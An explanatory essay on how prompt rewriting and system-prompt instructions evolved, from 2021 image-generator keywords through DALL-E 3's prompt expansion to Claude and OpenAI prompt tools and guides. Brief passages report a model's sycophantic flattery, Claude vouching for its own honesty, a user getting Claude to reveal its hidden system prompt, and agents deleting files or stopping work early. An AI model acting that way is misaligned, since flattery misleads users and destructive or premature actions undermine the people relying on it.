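OpenAI's template for a GPT-5.5 prompt leaves the programmer to fill in every heading. Prompt rewriting uses software to do some of that work. In 2023, the image generator DALL-E 3 became one of the first widely used products to rewrite prompts by default. By then, hobbyists had spent more than two years collecting words that made generated pictures look better.

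### "Unreal engine" and the sheep on the hillside

In 2021 many hobbyists made pictures by combining two models. VQGAN generates an image, and CLIP, whose weights OpenAI had released, scores how well the image matches the prompt. As the blogger minimaxir (2021) explained, VQGAN uses the score to improve the image, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times.

On 31 May 2021, Komatsuzaki (2021) posted that adding "unreal engine", the name of software that draws video game graphics, to a prompt dramatically improved the result, and that people were already calling this the "unreal engine trick". His sample picture, an "angel of air", came from the chat server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. Somebody else had made it, so when a reader typed the same words and got a different result, Komatsuzaki couldn't supply the settings. The trick may also be older than his post. According to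 *Tagnet*, a tool for exploring such keywords, many people had been looking for them before then.

That July, Janelle Shane published a fuller trial in *The art of asking nicely* on her blog, AI Weirdness. Her plain prompt, "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside", produced a dull hillside with sheep embedded in it. Adding "Amazing awesome and epic" made the picture noticeably better. A version with "trending on artstation" and "unreal engine" had richer colours and more dramatic light. Adding "dramatic atmospheric ultra high definition free desktop wallpaper" produced the most realistic landscape, but no recognisable sheep.

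Shane remarked that the program had been able to make the better pictures all along. This is an elicitation gap, although nobody measured its size. The keywords clearly improved the look of the pictures more than their content.

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022) described the practice more systematically. From October to December 2021, Oppenlaender made 885 images with VQGAN and CLIP and followed other users on Twitter. He called phrases such as "trending on artstation", "masterpiece" and "award-winning" quality boosters. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name had also become one, because it added texture and detail to almost any subject. He also noted that a long string of boosters can make the subject harder to control, which is consistent with Shane's missing sheep.

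The version he used always produces the same image from the same prompt and settings, so a user who changes only the words can be sure that they caused any difference. But one pair of pictures doesn't show whether a phrase would help with another subject, and users mostly judged the results by eye.

### Why a website's name improves a picture

CLIP learned from pictures on the web and the text that accompanied them. People seldom caption a picture "good", but the name "ArtStation" tends to appear beside polished pictures because professional illustrators show their work on that site. According to Oppenlaender, describing the image in detail is often not enough. The user has to imagine that the picture is already on the web and guess what people would have written about it.

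Suppose 10% of the hillside pictures in a model's training data are polished, and the words "trending on ArtStation" accompany 20% of the polished ones and 0.5% of the others. Among pictures with that phrase, the share of polished ones is

P(polished | phrase) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.005) ≈ 0.82

A model that reproduces the patterns in its data would then draw a polished hillside 82% of the time with the phrase and 10% of the time without it. VQGAN and CLIP search for an image with a high score, so they don't draw pictures in those proportions, but the score depends on the same associations between words and pictures.

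The work of the painter Zdzisław Beksiński, who had a distinctive style but never titled his works, is a test of this explanation. Oppenlaender reports that early systems struggled to put a chosen subject into a picture in Beksiński's style, and he attributes this to the missing titles. If the captions don't connect a style to subjects, the model has little basis for combining the two when prompted.

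The keywords soon appeared in the tools' own settings. Disco Diffusion, a free program popular with the same hobbyists, came with a sample prompt about a lighthouse that ended with the names of two painters and "Trending on artstation". A new prompt replaced the whole sample, so users had an example to copy, but the program added nothing to their own requests.

### DALL-E 3 and the longer captions

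If a picture's quality depends on users guessing how training images were captioned, a developer can change the captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. Web captions often leave out the background and the number, colours and positions of objects. Some don't describe the picture at all, such as "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", the text attached to a photograph of a bathtub.

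OpenAI replaced most of these captions in four steps:

1. Train a model to write captions for images.
2. Train it further on a small set of long captions that cover the surroundings, colours, style and any visible text as well as the main subject.
3. Have it write a new caption for every image in the training set.
4. Train the image generator on 95% new captions and 5% original ones.

The bathtub's new caption mentions the wooden wall behind it, three hanging lights, a large window and a potted plant. Betker and colleagues compared mixtures with different shares of the new captions and found that a larger share always gave a better match between prompt and image. They did not separate the captions' effect from that of the other improvements in DALL-E 3 itself. Outside work also supports the general idea. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* retrained another image generator, Stable Diffusion,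 on better captions, and the share of images people judged successful rose from 29.25% to 48.06%.

However, an image generator trained almost entirely on long captions will be less reliable when someone types a short prompt such as "a bathtub". Betker and colleagues give a simple example of the same problem, in which a model trained only on captions that start with a space will do badly on prompts that don't. To get the best results from its generator, OpenAI needed every prompt to be a detailed description, so it had GPT-4 write those descriptions.

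The instructions for GPT-4 said that users wanted "detailed, amazing images" and that it should turn their short prompts into descriptions of 15 to 80 words. One of the included examples expands the request "a man holding a sword" into a description of a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding up a sword that glows blue.

Betker and colleagues measured the effect using DrawBench, a set of prompts designed to be difficult. They gave three image generators both the original prompts and GPT-4's expanded versions. A version of GPT-4 that can process images judged whether each picture matched the original prompt.

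| Model | Original prompt | Expanded prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained more than twice as much as either of the others, as one would expect if its training had made long prompts more important. Long prompts weren't strictly necessary, though, because it did better with short prompts than its rivals did with long ones. OpenAI told the judge to ignore any objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so a picture of the man with the sword wouldn't be marked down for including the forest. The test could therefore show whether expansion helped the generator include what the user asked for, but not whether it added things the user didn't want.

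According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, GPT-4 talks with the user in ChatGPT and writes the prompts for DALL-E 3. ChatGPT users got this feature in October 2023, about 28 months after Komatsuzaki's post. They no longer had to collect keywords, because GPT-4 supplied the detail and style. OpenAI probably didn't take the idea from the hobbyists. Betker and colleagues cite no keyword guides, and they set out to make images follow the prompt, whereas the hobbyists mostly wanted better-looking images.

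### Rewriting switched on and off

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, studied prompting by users who have a particular picture in mind. In December 2023 they showed each participant one of 15 pictures, such as a marketing image or a photograph of a building, and asked for prompts that would reproduce it as closely as possible. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They received $4 each, and the best fifth received another $8. The final sample had 1,893 people.

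The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three groups. The first used DALL-E 2. The second used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt unchanged, which prevented most of the rewriting. The third used DALL-E 3 as OpenAI's API supplied it, with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. Participants didn't know which model they were using or that their prompts might be changed.

The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to measure how similar the images were to the target. A second measure, closer to human judgements of similarity, gave consistent results.

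People with the unaltered DALL-E 3 did better than people with DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale. To find out why, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. Write Q(m, p) for the average similarity when model m draws from prompts p, with p₂ for the prompts written for DALL-E 2 and p₃ for those written for DALL-E 3. Then

Q(DALL-E 3, p₃) − Q(DALL-E 2, p₂) = [Q(DALL-E 3, p₂) − Q(DALL-E 2, p₂)] + [Q(DALL-E 3, p₃) − Q(DALL-E 3, p₂)]

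The first bracket, what the better model adds to old prompts, came to 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The second, what people add by writing differently for the better model, came to 0.0079, or 48% (rounding accounts for the rest). The table gives each combination's advantage over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Prompts | Model that drew the image | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Written for DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
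| Written for DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3, little rewriting | 0.0084 |
| Written for DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3, little rewriting | 0.0164 |
| Written for DALL-E 3, then rewritten by GPT-4 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0069 |

People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the extra words were as descriptive of the picture as the rest. They learned to do this in a single session, without a guide, by looking at the images they got back. The first row shows that their prompts would have been little use on the older model. Adapting their prompts seems to have helped weaker and stronger participants about equally.

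Rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. Its users did about as well as they would have with prompts written for DALL-E 2 and no rewriting. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Rewriting may also have made it harder for users to learn, because someone who changes one word while GPT-4 changes twenty can't easily tell from the next picture what effect their own change had.

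These differences are small in absolute terms. The whole gain from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 was 0.19 standard deviations, and the estimate of the users' share is less certain than the estimate of the model's. The margin of error for the 58% figure runs from 40% to 76%. But because some rewriting still happened in the second group, the experiment may have understated the harm.

The task was also about the least favourable one for GPT-4's instructions, since someone copying a picture of a plain white office doesn't want it to be more amazing. OpenAI's result and Jahani and colleagues' result can both be right, because expansion helps when the user has left the details open but does harm when the user has already chosen them. Someone who types "a man holding a sword" for a birthday card, for example, may be delighted with an added forest. The software can't tell from a short prompt alone whether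 the user has details in mind.

One remedy is to show users the rewritten prompt before a model uses it. *PromptCharm* (2024), a research tool for making images, puts its refined prompt in a text box, where users can replace a keyword with one that has a similar or very different effect, or add popular ones. The program finds these keywords in DiffusionDB, a large collection of image prompts, so it automates the tip-sharing that hobbyists did by hand in 2021.

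### Anthropic's generator and improver

Tools that rewrite text prompts also mostly show users the rewritten version. They are for programmers, who may run the same prompt thousands of times with different data and so have good reason to read it first.

In May 2024, Anthropic added a prompt generator to its Console, the website where programmers manage their use of Claude. A programmer describes a task, and Claude writes a prompt template for it. Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console* (2024) explains that the generator runs on a long prompt. This prompt contains many task descriptions paired with finished templates, and it has Claude plan a template's structure before writing it. Anthropic published the whole prompt, so anyone could see which techniques it used.

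The prompt improver followed that November. It starts from an existing prompt, and Anthropic recommended it for prompts that programmers had written for another company's model and for those written by hand for Claude. Anthropic's *Improve your prompts in the developer console* lists what the improver adds. The last column of the table below comes from the guide Anthropic was publishing in November 2026.

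| Technique | Generator | Improver | Anthropic's later guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | A scratchpad before the answer | A separate section for analysis | Thinking is always on in several of the newest models |
| Examples | Sometimes writes its own | Puts existing ones in a standard format and adds reasoning to them | Recommended |
| XML tags, which mark where each part of a prompt begins and ends | Often, around long inputs | Around each part | Recommended |
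| A role | "You will be acting as a content moderator" | Present in the documented example | Recommended for behaviour and tone |
| A prefilled answer | Not listed | Added to fix the format | Rejected from Claude 4.6 on |

Nearly four years passed between the July 2020 tweets about step-by-step reasoning and the button in Anthropic's Console that applied it. The button isn't a default, but it let programmers use the technique without having heard of it. Anthropic quotes a data scientist at ZoomInfo, one of its customers, who said the generator had shown him techniques he hadn't been using.

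### One short prompt, before and after

Anthropic's documentation for the improver shows what it does to a prompt of about thirty words. The original gives Claude a list of Wikipedia article titles and a sentence, and asks which article the sentence came from. It also tells Claude, "Respond with just the article title and nothing else." The documented procedure has four steps:

1. The improver looks for examples in the prompt. This one has none.
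2. It drafts a structured template. The new version opens by describing Claude as "an intelligent text classification system" and puts the list and the sentence inside their own tags.
3. It adds instructions for reasoning. Claude must now list the key concepts in the sentence, compare each with the titles, rank the three best matches with explanations, and choose one. All of this goes inside a pair of analysis tags.
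4. It rewrites the examples to demonstrate the new reasoning. Again there are none, though the programmer could have supplied some.

The new prompt is nearly 190 words long, more than six times the length of the original. It also contains contradictory instructions, first to write an analysis and then, at the end, to output only the chosen title without any explanation. Claude may well resolve this sensibly by writing the analysis and then giving the title alone. But the programmer had asked for only the title, perhaps because another program was going to read it. That program would now need extra code to remove the several paragraphs of analysis before the title.

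Anthropic warns that its prompt improver's templates produce longer and slower responses, and recommends simpler prompts where speed or price matters. A programmer can tell the improver what was wrong with a result and have it try again, which the participants whose image prompts were rewritten could not do.

### What the claimed gains are worth

Anthropic reports that the prompt improver raised accuracy by 30% on a classification test and brought summaries to 100% compliance with a word limit. The tests described in the footnotes were small. In the classification test, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation, matched sentences to the titles of 500 Wikipedia articles. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 30% is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at 50%, a relative gain of 30% would raise it to 65%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would raise it to 80%.

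This appears to be the same task as in the documentation. If Anthropic also used the same original prompt, it compared a prompt that forbade written reasoning with one that required it. Most of the gain could then come from the reasoning steps, which a programmer could have added without the prompt improver by deleting "and nothing else" from the original prompt and asking for the steps.

The word-limit test used only ten articles. If Claude wrote one summary of each, a prompt that works three times out of four would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't report how often the original prompt succeeded. It says only that the generator's prompts often beat those written by beginners, and gives no figure. ZoomInfo estimated that it cut the time it spent refining prompts by 80%, but this doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

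The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* pointed out that the improver had no automated benchmark testing. However, the Console lets programmers compare results with an ideal answer and grade them on a five-point scale. Anyone relying on the improver needs these checks because it doesn't test whether the new prompt works better than the old one.

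Jahani and colleagues' experiment provides independent evidence about rewriting, but it concerns images, and they say that text needs separate research. The individual techniques are better understood. The Wharton tests found that telling a model to reason in steps usually helped older models and did little for reasoning models. Zheng and colleagues found that assigning a role didn't improve accuracy. On a current Claude model, the "intelligent text classification system" role and the required analysis probably add cost with little gain in accuracy. The examples and clearer layout are more likely to help, because the model can't work out by reasoning what format a programmer wants.

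The tools can also become outdated. In February 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6, Anthropic's documentation still listed prefilled answers among the things the improver adds and described the tool as compatible with every Claude model. If the improver was still adding prefilled answers, a programmer who used an improved prompt with Claude 4.6 would have received an error. Anthropic's later page on the Console's tools still described the improver as compatible with all models in July.

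OpenAI offers programmers similar tools. Its prompt generator, added to its testing site in October 2024, writes a prompt from a description of the task. Under the generator's instructions, which OpenAI published, the prompt should put reasoning before conclusions, include examples where they would help, and keep the user's own guidelines and examples as far as possible. The last requirement is a precaution against the fault that Jahani and colleagues found. OpenAI's optimizer, from 2025, edits an existing prompt and looks for conflicting instructions, unclear output formats and examples that don't match the rules. It is meant to catch conflicts like the one in the last lines of Anthropic's rewritten Wikipedia prompt.

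### The migration skill

By 2026 OpenAI was advising programmers to remove instructions from their prompts. When it released GPT-5.5 in the API that April, it also offered a way to update old projects automatically. A programmer opens the project in Codex, a coding agent, and types "$openai-docs migrate this project to gpt-5.5". The command loads a skill, a packaged set of instructions for a particular kind of job. Codex then edits the project's files, following OpenAI's upgrade guide, which includes some light instructions for rewriting prompts.

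OpenAI's *Model guidance* sets out the changes that Codex can apply. Some concern settings, such as the model's name and the amount of reasoning. The advice on prompts is mostly to shorten them:

- State the result you want and how to recognise success.
- Reduce or remove step-by-step instructions, unless the product needs those exact steps.
- Move descriptions of the output format out of the prompt and into Structured Outputs.
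- Delete the current date, which the model already has.

OpenAI says old prompts spell out the process because earlier models needed more help. With GPT-5.5, the extra instructions can add noise, restrict the model's search for a solution, or make its answers mechanical.

OpenAI's advice would remove most of the additions in Anthropic's rewritten Wikipedia prompt, including the four reasoning steps and the list of what to put in the analysis. A programmer could enforce the output format with Structured Outputs instead of describing it in the prompt, which would leave something close to the original thirty words. OpenAI also lists classification among the tasks that can run with reasoning switched off when speed is critical. This advice is for OpenAI's own model, and Anthropic might not agree with all of it for Claude. But between 2024 and 2026, rewriting tools went from adding reasoning steps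 to removing them, because training had made them unnecessary.

The skill fits awkwardly with OpenAI's separate advice to start from the smallest prompt that works and not to carry over every old instruction. An agent that edits an existing prompt starts with all the old instructions and is likely to keep any that look harmless, including some that a programmer starting afresh would never have written.

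It could also delete a line that matters. Suppose the hospital's dosage calculator has moved to a model that does not write units by habit, and its prompt still contains the pharmacist's sentence, "Write the unit beside every number before you calculate." This sentence is an obvious candidate for removal by a coding agent looking for step-by-step instructions, and it doesn't mention the mix-ups between milligrams and micrograms that led her to write it. The hospital's programmers have two protections that the people copying pictures in 2023 lacked. They can see the deletion among the changes to their files and reverse it, and they can follow OpenAI's advice to test the new prompt on representative examples, though this works only if the examples include a dose in micrograms.

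## Instructions added to Claude's system prompts and later deleted

Anthropic deletes instructions from its own prompts when a new model no longer seems to need them, much as OpenAI now advises programmers to do with theirs. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat products, so outsiders can see when it adds or deletes an instruction, but not why. A deletion may mean that Anthropic trained the behaviour into the next model, that the model improved in general, or that Anthropic moved the instruction to an unpublished part of the prompt.

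### The published archive

Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced the archive of system prompts on 26 August 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. The archive began with prompts dated 12 July 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024). Anthropic has since added prompts for later models and kept the old ones online. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026), Willison turned the archive into a series of dated files so that anyone can compare two versions word by word.

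In one of the first archived prompts, from July 2024, Anthropic instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think through maths and logic problems step by step before giving its final answer. Anthropic's chat users therefore had the technique by default no later than four years after kleptid's tweets. They may have had it earlier, but the archive doesn't go back any further.

Anthropic had removed the general instruction by the release of Claude 4 in May 2025. However, its system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 still had Claude recommend "encouraging step-by-step reasoning" to users who asked for prompting advice.

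### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

In 2024, users widely shared screenshots of chatbots that counted two r's in "strawberry". The mistake probably happens because models process text as tokens, each handled as a single unit. The word may be split into two or three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model needs to have learned how each token is spelled and has to add up the letters without writing anything down.

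By October 2024, Anthropic had put a remedy in the prompt for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was to write a number after each item it was counting. For "strawberry", that might give

s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y

Each letter is now a separate piece of text, and the last number is the answer. For long texts, Claude was to give an approximate count and explain that an exact count would require copying out the whole text.

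Anthropic shortened the counting instruction and made it stricter in the system prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Claude had to think step by step, number each word, letter or character, and answer only after it had finished counting. Anthropic left the instruction out of the system prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, about seven months after first adding it.

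Users exposed the fault, but the archive doesn't show who thought of the remedy. The remedy applies step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic had been recommending since 2023, to one kind of question. A neighbouring instruction applied quoting to familiar puzzles. Claude had to quote each of the puzzle's conditions from the user's message before answering, because people liked to trick models by changing one of them. Anthropic also added that instruction in October 2024 and had removed it by Claude 4.

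### Breunig's inference, and a better test

The blogger Drew Breunig (2025) called such instructions hot-fixes, a programmer's word for quick, temporary repairs. He argued that Anthropic first corrects a fault through the system prompt and then trains it out of the next model. He noted that the hot-fixes for Claude 3.7 were missing from Claude 4's prompt, and that Claude 4 still answered the strawberry question correctly. He concluded that reinforcement learning during post-training was "almost certainly" correcting these faults.

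The blogger lennxa, in *Claude 3.7 System Prompt*, quotes advice from Amanda Askell of Anthropic on developing a system prompt. She recommends collecting messages on which the model's default behaviour is wrong, then looking for a prompt that corrects it. A prompt written this way contains lines that each correct a particular fault, and some of these lines become unnecessary when a new model no longer has the faults they correct. Askell's advice doesn't explain how the new model lost those faults.

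The counting evidence fits at least three explanations. Anthropic may have trained Claude 4 on counting problems, as Breunig supposed. The model may have become better at reasoning in general and counted correctly as a result. Or it may have memorized the answer, because by 2025 many web pages explained that "strawberry" has three r's. The second explanation also involves post-training, so Breunig could be right that the improvement came from that stage even if Anthropic didn't specifically target counting.

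Suppose E is the evidence, a missing instruction and a correct answer. To compare specific training with general improvement, we can write

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | specific training) / P(E | general improvement)

Both explanations lead us to expect a correct answer from a model that no longer has the instruction, so seeing one changes the odds between them very little. If a correct answer had a probability of 0.95 under the first explanation and 0.85 under the second, it would multiply the odds in favour of the first by only about 1.12. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones would give a similar result.

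Breunig could have run a better test through the API, where the chat products' system prompts don't apply. He could have given Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 a few hundred unfamiliar words, with and without the counting instruction. If the instruction raised Claude 3.7's score from 60% to 95%, and Claude 4 scored 95% either way, the test would clearly show that the new model had made the instruction unnecessary.

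Breunig could then have tried related tasks that Anthropic was less likely to have trained on, such as naming the seventh letter of a word. Equal progress on those would suggest general improvement rather than specific training. He would also have needed to control the reasoning setting, which users had been able to turn on or off since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He doesn't mention which setting he used for Claude 4.

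His claim that all the hot-fixes had gone is also too broad. In the earlier part of his analysis, republished by O'Reilly, Breunig counted a line stating that Donald Trump was president among the hot-fixes. Claude 3.7's training data ended in October 2024, before the election, so it didn't include the result. The line was still in the published prompts for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Unlike a reader of the archive, Breunig had the full prompts, including the text that Anthropic doesn't publish. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had merely moved the counting instruction into the unpublished text. A user named Ásgeir Thor Johnson had persuaded Claude to reveal the earlier prompt, which was 16,739 words long. Nearly 80% of it concerned tools such as web search.

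### Later deletions, and one that didn't last

Claude 4 launched with a new instruction in its prompt not to begin a response by praising the user's question. Breunig connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become notorious for flattery about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 differently. If the hot-fix theory was right, the instruction should have disappeared after the next round of training. It was still in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, but it was gone from the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

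This is better evidence than the strawberry question. The theory predicted the deletion, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a programmer's comparison of two versions of Claude Code, says Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.5 as less sycophantic. Anthropic has not publicly connected the training to the deleted line, but the connection is plausible here.

The table follows this instruction and several others through the archive.

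| Instruction | In the prompt by | Gone by |
|---|---|---|
| Don't open with "Certainly!" | Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 |
| Don't add remarks such as "I aim to be direct" | Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Claude 4, May 2025 |
| Number the letters when counting | Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Claude 4, May 2025 |
| Don't open with praise | Claude 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
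| Donald Trump is president | Claude 3.7, by May 2025 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 |

*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) documents the last two deletions. The deletion of the line about Trump has the clearest cause of any in the table. Newer training data gave Opus 4.7 reliable knowledge up to January 2026, a year after the inauguration, so the model no longer needed the fact in its prompt. This change did not require reinforcement learning.

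Anthropic deleted the ban on "genuinely" and the other two words along with an instruction not to describe actions between asterisks. Willison wrote that this was "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way", as Breunig had also inferred. In September 2026, however, Anthropic put the ban into the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reported in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that the ban now came with an explanation that such words sound disingenuous.

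Either Opus 4.7 had never fully lost the habit, or Fable 5.1 had picked it up again. The second is quite possible, because a trained behaviour is stored in one model's weights and the next model's training may not reproduce it. The similar ban on "I aim to be direct", from October 2024, suggests that Claude's tendency to vouch for its own honesty is hard to train away permanently. An instruction is easier to carry over, since Anthropic only has to paste it into the next prompt.

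Deleting old instructions hasn't made the chat prompt steadily shorter. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, the programmer Flavio counted about 350 words for Claude Opus 3, 1,706 for Opus 4, 3,678 for Opus 4.7 and 3,227 for Opus 5. Many of the additions have little to do with the model's ability, such as current facts about Anthropic's products. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section on song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence.

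Willison also found that an instruction missing from a published prompt may still be in use. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude use a special tool to end an abusive conversation after one warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model produced detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate, unpublished block of instructions. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but the exchange shows why an instruction's absence from the published prompts is weak evidence that Claude no longer receives it.

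### The 80% cut in Claude Code

Claude Code has its own system prompt, which Anthropic doesn't publish, though parts of it are visible while the program is running. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the versions before and after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169, and Anthropic mostly softened its commands. For example, "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines" became a remark that concise responses are generally shorter than four lines.

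In July 2026 Anthropic made a much larger cut, removing over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team announced the change in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) and reported "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". He and his colleague Cat Wu had discussed it earlier that month in an interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The table gives examples from both.

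| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in code | "default to writing no comments", and never more than one short line | "match its comment density, naming, and idiom", meaning those of the surrounding code |
| Changes to what users see on screen | Always verify them | Run the app to check larger changes |
| The to-do list tool | Examples of how to use it | Three named states for each task, which suggest how to use it |
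| Code review | Detailed instructions in the system prompt | A separate skill that Claude loads when it needs it |

The first of Shihipar's two main reasons for the cut is that instructions from different places conflicted. In records of Anthropic's use of Claude Code, one request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, a skill and the user had each supplied a rule. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but only after spending effort on the contradiction.

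Wu also described a problem with rules that were right about 90% of the time but that Claude received every time. For instance, a rule to verify every visible change wastes time when a programmer has only asked Claude to replace one word. If a prompt contained ten such rules and their exceptions were independent, all ten would suit only about 35% of requests (0.9¹⁰).

The second reason concerns examples, which Anthropic had long recommended. Shihipar said that the early Claude 4 models needed many of them, but that newer models did better without them because they were more creative than the examples. He meant examples of how to use tools and approach tasks, which may have many good solutions. His point doesn't rule out using examples to set an output format, and Anthropic's general prompting guide still recommended examples in November 2026. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent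 of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar describes prompts that started short, grew as models became better at following them, and are now shrinking again.

Anthropic deleted less instruction than the 80% figure suggests, because it moved the guidance on code review and verification into skills and the guidance on tools into the tools' descriptions. Claude now loads some of this material only when a task calls for it. It may still read much of the old text when a programmer asks for a code review, but it won't for a small correction.

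In September 2025, Anthropic had already deleted a ban on comments and an instruction to imitate the style of the existing code. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* suggested that reinforcement learning had made these instructions unnecessary. But the prompt that Anthropic cut in 2026 contained a ban on comments, and the new rule that replaced it is an instruction to imitate the existing code. Both instructions seem to have come back in different words, so training had probably not made them unnecessary in 2025.

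### One prompt for each model

Anthropic now maintains a different system prompt for each model, and older models still get the full one, which suggests that the deleted instructions still improve those models' results. Anthropic reports that without the strict rules, older models often wrote incorrect comments, so it accepted that the rules would sometimes be wrong. It has removed the instructions only for models that it thinks can make good decisions without them.

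Programmers who build their own tools have to make the same decision for every model they use. Someone who saves money by sending easy tasks to a small model may need a long prompt for that model and a short one for the large model. Willison asked whether the large model could write the detailed instructions for the small one. Wu replied that her team had no hard data on this.

Anthropic turned its conclusions into a Claude Code command, claude doctor, which users can run by typing "/doctor". It shortens their skills and the files of standing instructions they keep for each project. Anthropic recommends leaving out anything Claude could learn from the code and using most of the space for what is unusual about the project. The advice is sensible, but Anthropic published no results for the command. Like OpenAI's migration skill, claude doctor could delete an instruction whose purpose isn't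 obvious from its wording.

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can estimate the size of the cut from extracted prompts. Willison intercepts Claude Code's prompts with a proxy, a program that records what Claude Code sends to the model. In *claude-code-changelog*, marckrenn keeps extracted prompts from successive versions for comparison, and warns that the token totals are estimates. When Willison asked Anthropic to publish the prompts officially, Wu said she would note it as a feature request.

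They can't check the claim of no measurable loss, because Anthropic didn't release the scores, the number of tasks or the margin of error. The number of tasks matters a great deal. If each prompt gets one attempt at n tasks and solves a share p of them, the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With 500 tasks and a success rate of 80%, the margin of error on the difference between two runs is about five percentage points, so a real loss of three points could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic may have used far more tasks, or repeated them, which would make the test more sensitive.

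The type of test also matters. Wu said her team mainly measures capability, such as whether Claude fixes the bug and passes all the tests. Code can pass every test and still have misleading comments, which the old rule was meant to prevent. The team is building more tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. When Willison asked whether she could be sure that a prompt change improved the results, she said they "don't have complete confidence", though they do a lot to avoid making performance worse.

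Rare accidents are the hardest to detect. Shihipar said Anthropic originally gave Claude Code strong guidance to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files. If a shorter prompt caused an accident once in a thousand tasks, a test of 500 tasks would miss it about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Anthropic seems to have treated some of these risks differently in September 2025, when it softened most of Claude Code's prompt but added stricter rules for git, the program that stores a project's history. These included a ban on irreversible commands unless the user explicitly asks for them.

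An independent programmer could test much of this by running the same new model on public coding tasks with the extracted prompts from before and after the cut. The results would be approximate, because the tools and skills changed at the same time. Flavio reports that Anthropic has added at least one new rule to the prompt since the cut.

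## Reminders to persist and plan in OpenAI's guides, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

Anthropic had to restore its ban on "genuinely" to Claude's prompt after leaving it out for one model. OpenAI's prompting guides similarly brought back a more important instruction, which tells a model to keep working until the task is done.

The instruction is for agents, which are models that a harness runs repeatedly to complete a task with tools. On each run, the model writes either a tool call, for example to open a file, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A message without a tool call ends the turn, so a model that writes "I've found the bug. Shall I fix it?" stops work until the user replies.

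The risk of stopping too early compounds over a long task, as the risk of error does in a chain of reasoning. A model with a 5% chance of stopping too early at each of 20 steps has only a 36% chance of reaching the end. If the chance at each step is 1%, it has an 82% chance. A sentence in the prompt that slightly lowers the risk at each step can therefore make the model much more likely to finish.

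### Three reminders for GPT-4.1

In OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, from April 2025, the company recommends three reminders for every agent's prompt:

- Persistence: keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and end the turn only when sure that the problem is solved.
- Tool use: when unsure about a file or the structure of the code, look it up instead of guessing.
- Planning (optional): write out a plan before each tool call and reflect on the results of earlier ones.

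OpenAI reports that the three reminders raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". This benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and the model has to change the code to pass a set of tests. In OpenAI's experiments, planning increased the pass rate by 4%.

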